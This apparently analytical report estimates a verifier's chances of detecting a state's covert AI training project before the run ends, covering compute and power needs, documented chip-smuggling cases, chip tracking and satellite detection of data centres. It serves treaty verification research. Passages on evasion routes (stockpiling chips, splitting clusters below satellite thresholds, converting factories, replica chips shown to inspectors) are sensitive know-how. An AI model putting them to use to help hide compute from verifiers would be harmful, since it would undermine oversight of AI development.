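# How likely a hidden AI computing project is to be caught before its training run finishes

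## What a hidden AI project has to do, and what counts as catching it in time

A covert AI project is an attempt to train or run a large AI model on computing hardware hidden from the verifier. The verifier is anyone who has the right to monitor such hardware or is trying to, whether an inspectorate, a treaty partner or an intelligence service. A government might start a covert project to evade a treaty, or a company might start one to evade its own government's licensing rules.

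There is no list of past cases from which to estimate the verifier's chances of catching a hidden project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. An estimate therefore has to be based on what a project must buy, build and switch on, and on how often anyone notices comparable activity.

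### What a large training run needs

A training run is the continuous computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum that a pocket calculator could do. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models and hardware, estimates about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. A 2024 iPad Pro would have needed about 400,000 years to do the same computation, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

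Developers cut training time to months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, connected by very fast links. The common unit for comparing stocks of different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4. Very few firms can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, so a covert project has to use chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

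The chips sit close together to keep the links fast, and they get hot. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and big chillers or cooling towers release it into the air. These have to stand outdoors, so they show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists backup generators and electrical substations as the two other features that identify an AI data centre from above.

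Cooling and supporting hardware also use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a site using Nvidia's GB200 systems draws 2.44 watts at peak for every watt used by its chips.

A hidden project also needs people. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers from several organisations in July 2025, counting only the construction crew. Abilene is very large, at roughly a million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and a smaller site would need fewer workers. But it would still need electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers, guards and AI researchers.

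### Why limits on AI depend on finding undeclared computing

Most proposals for international limits on AI rely on controlling chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that AI development needs hardware, data and algorithms, and that hardware is the easiest of these to put under controls that another state can check, because it is physical. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is a fairly strict example. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

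Rules like these can be enforced only on chips that somebody has declared or found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking that declared uses of computing are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Cameras, power meters and logs on the chips can help a lot with the first task, but not with finding a building that no inspector knows exists. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed regimes, they found more attention to making sure monitored facilities comply than to finding hidden ones.

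To estimate how many chips could go unaccounted for, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but it had located the facilities for only 15%, using only public sources and looking only at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Most of those probably have innocent uses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for undeclared facilities that a state might set up to evade a treaty, and examines whether the seabed could hold them.

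Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's total. That seems right, because a hundred thousand chips can train the same model whether they are 1% of the world's stock or 0.1%. Old chips in a warehouse could therefore still matter after new production has made them a tiny share of the total.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. If tracking worked perfectly from the first day of an agreement, the verifier would have to search only for chips that had already been sold. In practice some new chips may also go untracked, and the verifier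 would then have to search for the sites that house them.

### An example project and its five stages

Suppose a state signs a treaty that forbids large training runs and then tries to train a frontier model anyway. It plans to put 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, where they would draw about 130 MW. The project has five stages, and each leaves its own traces.

| Stage | Months | What the project does | Traces |
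|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 0–9 | Buys or diverts the chips | Sales and shipping records, payments, gaps in production accounts, talk among traders |
| Construction | 9–18 | Builds or converts a site | Cleared land, building crews, permits, cooling equipment |
| Power supply | 18–24 | Connects the load, installs and tests the racks | Substation, transmission lines, gas turbines, utility records |
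| Training | 24–27 | Runs the cluster day and night | Waste heat, steady electricity demand, communications, staff who know the purpose |
| Model use | 27 onwards | Puts the model to work | Continuing demand for computing, unexplained capabilities, leaks |

Each stage has a stage detection probability, which is the chance that the verifier detects the project during that stage, given that it had not done so earlier. The formulas for combining the stages have to allow for this condition, because a project that reaches month 18 unnoticed has already benefited from some skill or luck.

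The size of the run follows from the number of chips. Large clusters never reach their theoretical speed; 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days that gives

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3×10²⁶ operations.

This is about three-fifths of the estimate for Grok 4 and 300 times the ceiling in the treaty draft. The 90 days are also realistic. A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, said that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3, and that runs had been getting about 30% longer each year.

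The 130 MW figure is a rough estimate. The power formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power, 700 W for an H100, by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network hardware. That gives 127 MW for 100,000 chips, or 145 MW after a further factor of 1.14 for cooling and losses. Real machines draw less than their rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW, peaked at about 8.4 kW during training. At that ratio, the same site would draw about 120 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives 100 MW, while the overhead factor of 2.44 for the GB200 systems would give 171 MW if it applied to H100s. The 130 MW figure is near the middle of these estimates and is roughly what 108,000 average American homes draw. Newer chips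 would need less power for the same computing, since Epoch AI estimates that computing per watt improves by about 26% a year.

The project's spending also leaves evidence. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost around $3 billion. Adding servers and networking using Epoch AI's multipliers, then subtracting a bulk discount that a covert buyer may not get, brings the hardware total to a little over $5 billion.

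xAI trained Grok 4 in a project of about this size, though not a secret one, at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which opened at 140 MW. That is modest by the standards of late 2026, when Epoch AI's list of known sites includes several with seven to ten times as much computing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow nearly fortyfold during the project's 27 months, and the secret model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. If a treaty stopped everyone else's training from growing, the same model would be worth having.

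The dates are assumptions, but plausible ones. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation at the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks. The example project takes 15 months from first digging to first training, but its site is much smaller. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network before first operation. That is close to the six months in the table. The nine months for chips are more of a guess. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes lengthy negotiation and delivery even for lawful purchases of tens of thousands of chips, and a buyer who has to hide might need longer.

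### Signal, detection, confirmation, action

When people say that a satellite or an informant "caught" a secret project, they can mean any of four events. These can happen months apart, and a project can survive the first three.

The first event is a suspicious signal. For example, in month 17 an analyst looking at satellite images might see a row of chillers being installed beside a plain warehouse. The building could be a cold store or a legal data centre. Verifiers collect signals like this all the time, and most don't lead them to a hidden project.

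Detection happens when the verifier's own analysts believe they are looking at a covert project. Perhaps the warehouse is getting a far larger grid connection than its declared owner could use, and a shipment of servers vanished in the same region the year before. By now it is month 19. The analysts may still be wrong, and even if they are right, they may be unable to prove it without exposing an informant or an intercepted call.

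Confirmation means evidence that convinces others, such as a treaty council, allied governments or a sceptical head of state. An inspection provides the clearest evidence, since anyone who walks into a large data centre can see at once what it is. The suspect can refuse entry, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. That would make some refusals a kind of confirmation.

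The last event is an action that stops the project, whether the state backs down under pressure, inspectors take control of the chips, or somebody sabotages or bombs the site. Response time runs from the first detection to this action.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets out one possible formal sequence from suspicion to response. A party with a concern notifies the suspect, which has five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the party can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows parties to use cyber sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes. The procedure is weakest between detection and confirmation,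 because the council approves inspections by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Estimates of detection often stop before the end of this chain. Koopmanschap and Barten say they treat detection as the endpoint and leave the response unspecified, which is sensible for a study of detection methods. But a 90% chance of detecting a project does not mean a 90% chance of stopping it. A high rate of suspicious signals shows even less, since a verifier that finds every warehouse with a chiller suspicious will never miss a covert project but won't convince anyone that it has found one.

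### Three deadlines

Whether a hidden project is caught "in time" depends on the deadline. The loosest standard counts detection at any point, even years after the model is in use. Late detection is still useful, mostly because the fear of it can deter projects. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training runs through chips, assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which is willing to break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. A good chance of exposure at any date may keep such an adversary from starting a project, but it will not deter a state that expects the finished model to make exposure irrelevant.

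The second deadline is the end of the training run, month 27 in the example. The trained model is then a file, which Shavit notes others can copy undetectably and run on consumer hardware. Seizing 100,000 chips in month 28 takes away the means of training the next model but doesn't remove any copies of this one.

The strictest deadline, *early enough to stop it*, requires the verifier to detect the project in time to confirm the finding and stop the project before its training run finishes in month 27. The last useful date is therefore month 27 minus the response time. If the response takes one month, the verifier has until month 26. If it takes three months, the verifier has until month 24, when the run begins, so any evidence from the training itself comes too late. If it takes six months, the verifier has until month 21, when the electrical work is still under way.

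The end of the training run is the natural deadline for catching a hidden project, because that is when the project has what it set out to get, but a verifier would much rather act in month 24 than in month 26. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster passes the treaty draft's 10²⁴ limit about seven hours after training starts, so a verifier that wants to prevent any breach effectively has to act before then. An interrupted run also still has value, because developers save copies of the model as they go. The copy from day 45 would already reflect half the run's computation, 150 times the limit, so stopping the project has to include getting hold of those copies.

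### When stages overlap, shrink or disappear

In real projects, the stages that the table lists in sequence would overlap. A sensible manager would start digging when the first chips arrived, or before, rather than leave $3 billion worth of chips in crates for nine months or more during construction. Large sites also come into operation building by building, and training can begin on part of a cluster. Overlap shortens the project, which gives the verifier less time. But it also produces several kinds of trace at once, which makes it easier to connect a missing shipment with a new substation.

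Three months may instead be too short an estimate of how long a covert project would need to run its cluster. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run made up less than a quarter of research computing. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. A covert project that had to do all of this on its own cluster would need at least nine more months of computing before the final run. It could avoid most of that extra computing time by copying published methods, or by running its experiments on declared hardware under an innocent description.

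Chips stockpiled before an agreement make the biggest difference, because the first stage, acquiring the chips, is over before the verifier starts work and only old paperwork remains as evidence of it. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed deal between the United States and China, cites an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in giant data centres and the rest can be traced through customer records. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough to supply the example project three times over if they all ended up in the same hands. A state with such a stockpile would start at construction and need 18 months to finish a model instead of 27.

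Converting an existing building saves time too. The investment firm BOND reports that xAI had Colossus running in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, after others had told the company to expect 24 months. At that pace the example project would finish in month 16, or in month seven if it had stockpiled chips. Few covert projects could move as fast as a company that had no need to hide. A factory that already uses a lot of electricity is still attractive to convert, because its power lines are in place and have an innocent explanation. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter. However, conversion does not remove all traces of the power stage. xAI brought in gas turbines at Memphis, and researchers at the University of Tennessee later found that nitrogen dioxide levels had spiked in the surrounding neighbourhoods.

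The project can also split its work among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and Harack and colleagues, who chose pessimistic assumptions, assume that this loses almost no efficiency. Epoch AI is less sure, because a network across several data centres has more points of failure. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 6.5 MW each, below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite search starts to become unreliable. The timeline hardly changes, except that small sites may be built faster. Getting the chips is no easier, since the project still needs all 100,000. It also has to explain twenty grid connections, and workers at any of the twenty sites might reveal the project.

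## Detecting the acquisition of chips

The example project has to gather 100,000 H100-equivalents within nine months, however it arranges its sites. It can buy chips through a front company and ship them on, take them from a factory that under-reports its output, remove them from a declared data centre, or draw on a stockpile built up before the agreement. The verifier's chance of exposing the acquisition ranges from fair to very low, depending on the route.

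### The routes and what can expose them

Most known smuggling of AI chips works by diversion. A company in a country where the sale is legal orders servers, says it will use them itself, and sends them on to a buyer the seller could not legally have supplied. Invoices and customs declarations show how many servers the company bought, so an investigator can compare that number with the company's floor space and electricity supply. In a case involving the American server maker Supermicro, prosecutors alleged that a front company could not store or use as many servers as it was ordering.

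Large orders can also trigger inspections. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, mentions a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. The inspectors went to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

A factory could also make more chips than it reports. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts methods from nuclear inspections to this problem: meters on the chip-making machines, checks on how much material the factory buys, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the site. Inspectors can compare materials with output, but factories scrap faulty chips, so a shortfall within the normal rate of waste could pass as scrap unless inspectors count the rejects too. An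 owner could also report melting down old chips that it had kept, so Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction.

To catch removals from declared sites, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from a register and ask the operator to produce those chips. Baker's formula for the number of chips to check in each round is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number missing, and p is the desired chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If a register covered all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count and 100,000 were missing, inspectors would have to check only about 460 for a 90% chance. If they did this every three months while the project removed chips at a steady pace, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one gap by month nine.

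Real inspectors would do much worse. The missing chips would be about one in 200 of the total. If clerks had misrecorded another one in 200, half of the gaps would be innocent, so a single gap would prove little. The operator could also show inspectors a fake chip. A better check would use a secret key stored inside each chip to verify its identity. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by the most capable states.

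If a state stockpiled chips before the agreement, the verifier has to rely on old invoices, customs files and people's memories. Informants can help here, as with the other routes, because moving 100,000 chips takes a lot of people. The Supermicro scheme allegedly involved company insiders, executives of the front company, outside brokers and a shipping firm. Traders in smuggled chips are also fairly willing to talk. Epoch AI recounts that *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. But those traders were looking for customers, and a state buying for its own project has no need to advertise, so a verifier could not count on finding it this way.

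### How long diversion ran before exposure

The US Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that in the Supermicro case a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example project needs. At the same average price, the April and May shipments came to about 29,000.

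Supermicro's compliance team audited the front company's stock in August 2025, eight to 19 months after the purchases began. By then the real servers were gone, and the defendants had allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras later recorded them preparing some of the replicas, with matching serial-number stickers, for a US Department of Commerce inspection. The charges became public at least 15 months after the first purchases. Officials knew earlier, since the government put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty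 to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that started in 2023, shows how long a suspicion can stay unresolved. According to the US government's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), the Department of Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officers. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, between six and 17 months after the investigation began.

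Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore had also been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. Malaysian police opened an investigation into chip diversion as early as that April, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). Yet the United States did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

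It is still not publicly clear whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. Press figures quoted by Epoch AI put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips.

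Small schemes can last as long as big ones. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a conspiracy that prosecutors say ran for 26 months, from September 2023 to November 2025, while the example project would need only nine months.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally permit.

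Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China combines two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, concerns chips leaving the legal supply chain. Resale evidence concerns the market for those chips inside China. A smuggled chip normally leaves a trace in both, so Epoch AI could estimate the total separately from each kind of evidence and compare the results. For each estimate, it ran a simulation many times, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs.

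Known allegations of chip diversion add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, 89% of them from Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI adjusts this total for doubtful allegations and for cases that nobody has found. A rough version of the calculation starts with its assumptions that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that around 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. Its central assumption is that public reports cover 25% of all diversion, which raises the estimate to roughly 610,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000.

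On the resale side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It estimates that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, and that each usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It sets a higher upper limit on sales for the months in 2025 when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It then scales the result up, because it assumes only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

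The two medians agree, but the ranges are so wide that this is only weak confirmation. The combined range is narrower than either separate range partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated values, which makes extreme results rarer.

Earlier estimates don't provide much independent support for Epoch AI's estimate either. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025, and the combined figures come to about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the Center's study, so an error in that study could affect all three estimates.

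### The missing denominator

The detection rate can't be calculated from the known cases alone, because it also depends on how many schemes went undiscovered. The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. The authorities would have caught half of all schemes if another six went undiscovered, but only a tenth if another 54 did.

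Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is an assumption in its model, so it does not fill this gap. It draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI prefers these to a comparison with drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud, and catching one repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note puts the upper end at 60%. If the 150,000 chips from the rough calculation are 10% of the total, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is 190,000. This is close to Epoch AI's published range for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty about how much smuggling there has been comes from not knowing what share goes undetected.

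The resale evidence partly solves this problem because it gives an estimate of total smuggled chips that does not rely on the assumed detection rate. Dividing the 150,000 chips in publicly known cases by the median resale estimate of 700,000 suggests that about a fifth of smuggled chips belong to known cases. Given the range of the resale estimate, that share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Investigators could better estimate how much of the market known schemes supply by reading serial numbers on a sample of chips for sale in China and checking how many came from those schemes. If a tenth of a reasonably representative sample did, known schemes would account for about a tenth of the market. Even the overlap between the best-documented cases is still unclear. The *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips on sale in China in mid-2025, many in Supermicro servers,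 but Epoch AI could not tell how many had come through the front company in the indictment.

Even a good estimate of this share would need adjusting to serve as a stage detection probability. It counts chips, but the verifier needs the chance of catching a single scheme of a given size. Large schemes are probably caught more often, since they involve bigger orders and more people, but that is hard to confirm because the data omit undiscovered ones. The share also includes cases that came to light only after years. The schemes that have stayed hidden longest aren't in the record, so known cases probably understate how long diversion typically lasts.

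Detecting smuggled chips is also different from intercepting them. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that an American operation called Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million worth of AI chips bound for China and other restricted places. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth nearly $12 billion, so the seizure was about 0.4% of that flow.

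It is also unclear how well this would apply under a treaty. Export enforcement today is weaker than a treaty regime could be. American officials have to follow goods through several foreign countries, they have no inspectors in the chip factories, and a seller's own compliance team may be the first to check a buyer. A treaty could provide a register of all new chips and a right to inspect them. But the smugglers in these cases were businesspeople trying to make money, while a state running a covert project could order its customs service to cooperate and would not have to find buyers.

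### Missing chips and unlocated chips

A verifier that notices missing chips knows that somebody may have a hidden cluster, but not where the cluster is or what it is for. Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated chips could be in China, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia never visited. Even chips known to have reached China may have an ordinary use. The $120 million order that prompted Nvidia's inspection was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

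For the same reason, counts of chip ownership are a poor guide to how many chips are hidden. In Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known firms and unknown ones. Epoch AI works from public sources, and a university or a small cloud company may never publish how many chips it owns, even though the seller and the local electricity company might know exactly where those chips are.

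A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. A count based on purchases would have credited Megaspeed with all 136,000 of its chips without showing where they were.

If 100,000 chips disappear on the way to a particular region, analysts can examine that region's construction sites and grid connections more closely. But the missing chips alone will often be too little evidence to count as detection of a covert project.

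### Why track chips first, and which chips tracking misses

Scher and Thiergart would start by looking for chips rather than buildings, partly because a state could split a training run among data centres small enough to hide. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, enough for a cluster of 5,000 H100s. A state could also use power sources that are already secret or military. The United States, for example, has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

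Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than data centres are to what an agreement is meant to control. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power consumption when they wrote in 2024, so inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data centre would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some would hold classified government networks, and states would resist letting inspectors in. AI's share has probably grown since then, so less of the inspectors' effort would be wasted, but the secrecy problem would remain.

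They also point out that fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so a verifier could station people at all of them, which it could not do at every large building with a good electricity supply. This seems the strongest of their arguments, because it does not depend on how small a data centre can get. If the verifier registers every chip at the factory and follows it to a monitored site, a covert project has to break the chain of custody somewhere, and the verifier can put a camera or an inspector at each place where that could happen. Baker counts at least five layers of defence in a system of this kind and judges that some of them could each catch a serious violation at least 90% of the time. However, no one has yet run such a system for chips, and Baker's confidence comes mostly from the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control.

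Chips that left the factory before tracking began are the weak point in detection. Scher and Thiergart say that millions already exist and that, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. They think strong political will, domestic and international laws, and the small number of manufacturers could help to find a significant share, but warn that a lost or stolen chip would be hard to find because it looks like any other computer from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is enough for ten projects the size of the example. Even the more optimistic estimate in *Introducing Plan A* leaves enough for three.

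Smuggled chips make the problem worse. The 660,000 in Epoch AI's estimate are spread among many buyers, so they do not form a hidden cluster that is ready to use. China's government could probably locate many of them, since selling them is legal there, but it might not declare them to a treaty partner.

The argument for tracking chips is good for new chips but much weaker for old ones. Scher and Thiergart also recommend watching data centres. The verifier would need to do this most in the early years of an agreement, when old chips would still make up most of the world's computing power.

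### A range for this stage

The estimates below are judgements about a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the first two rows, the project has nine months to obtain them.

| Situation | Chance that the verifier notices missing chips | Chance that it detects the covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion under today's export enforcement | 7–25% | 4–12% |
| Diversion or removal under well-established chip tracking | 70–95% | 50–85% |
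| Stockpile from before the agreement | 10–30% | 2–10% |

The figures for today's enforcement start from the comparison with the resale market, which suggested that about a fifth of smuggled chips belong to known cases. A scheme this large would probably stand out more, so its chance of ever being discovered might be 20–50%. The known cases took a long time to surface, so perhaps a third to a half of discoveries would come within nine months, which makes the chance of discovery in that time 7–25%. Only about half of those discoveries would lead analysts to a covert project, because analysts would often mistake the scheme for smuggling for profit.

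If chip tracking were well established, the sampling calculation and Baker's assessment would support probabilities above 90%. The table gives lower ones because registers contain errors, operators can present fake chips, and nobody has tested the system against a determined state. Moving from noticing to detecting would be easier than it is today, because the loss of 100,000 registered chips would have few innocent explanations.

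If the project used stockpiled chips, the verifier might find that the state had declared fewer chips than old sales records show. But the project's chips would be about a tenth of all those unaccounted for, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

The example project buys or diverts its chips just after its government signs a treaty, when tracking would be new and incomplete. If tracking were as likely to work well as to add nothing to today's enforcement, the chance of detection would average just under 40%. But the project would look for a route that tracking did not yet cover, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of detection at this stage is about 25%, with a range from 10% to 50%.

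A register of existing chips, drawn up before the treaty took effect, would raise the estimate more than anything else, because it would shrink the untraceable stockpile. Factory inspectors and tamper-resistant keys would help trace new chips. Evidence that a state already held a large undeclared stock, or could make good chips in factories closed to inspectors, would lower the estimate towards the bottom of the range.

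Inspections are also less likely to catch a project that needs fewer chips, and the number needed is falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, two years of progress would reduce the project's needs from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 11,000. Inspectors drawing random serial numbers from the same register would then have to check about 4,200 chips in each round, instead of 460, for the same 90% chance of finding a missing chip.

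## Detecting the building and its power supply

A verifier that misses the chips gets another chance to detect the example project from month 9, when the project starts preparing a building for them. A trained analyst who looks closely at a finished data centre that draws 130 MW will find it hard to mistake for anything else. But the analyst first has to pick it out from all the other large buildings in the country, and most of the features that identify it appear only when construction is nearly finished.

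### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides construction into steps that an analyst can see from above. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, add a roof and cladding, and finally install cooling equipment and substations. Until that last step, the building could be a warehouse or a factory, although the foundations can reveal how many rows of racks the builder plans to install if they are seen before the roof goes on.

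Cooling equipment is the most useful feature, because its size also shows roughly how much power the site will use. Cooling towers look like blocks with a few very large fans on top, and air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with many small ones. Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches a permit for the site. At that rate, the example project would need only five towers. Epoch AI's estimates for other sites were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, misidentifying the type of equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

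Backup generators look like neat rows of shipping containers. A substation usually appears as a grey yard full of transformers and metal frames, although in China and the Gulf it is often inside a building. Warehouses have lorries and loading bays along the walls where a data centre has this machinery. One exception is Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

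The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and their low-resolution images are free. Each pixel covers a ten-metre square, which is enough to notice cleared land or a new roof but not to recognise a chiller. SynMax advertises weekly satellite observation of major construction projects around the world through its commercial monitoring service, *Vulcan*.

Sharp images are less frequent unless somebody orders them. A Federation of American Scientists analyst who followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, had eight public images from 18 months, with one gap of more than five months. At that rate, there would be only about four images of the example project's whole construction stage. A government can direct satellites to take more. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre,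 so one pass over a country of a million square kilometres would cost at least $15 million. Many governments could afford that every few months, but they would also need a good way to search the images.

### Why finding a site is harder than tracking one

The Ajman images show how well tracking works once an analyst knows where to look. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists does not consider such images well suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown, because the buildings may look too generic.

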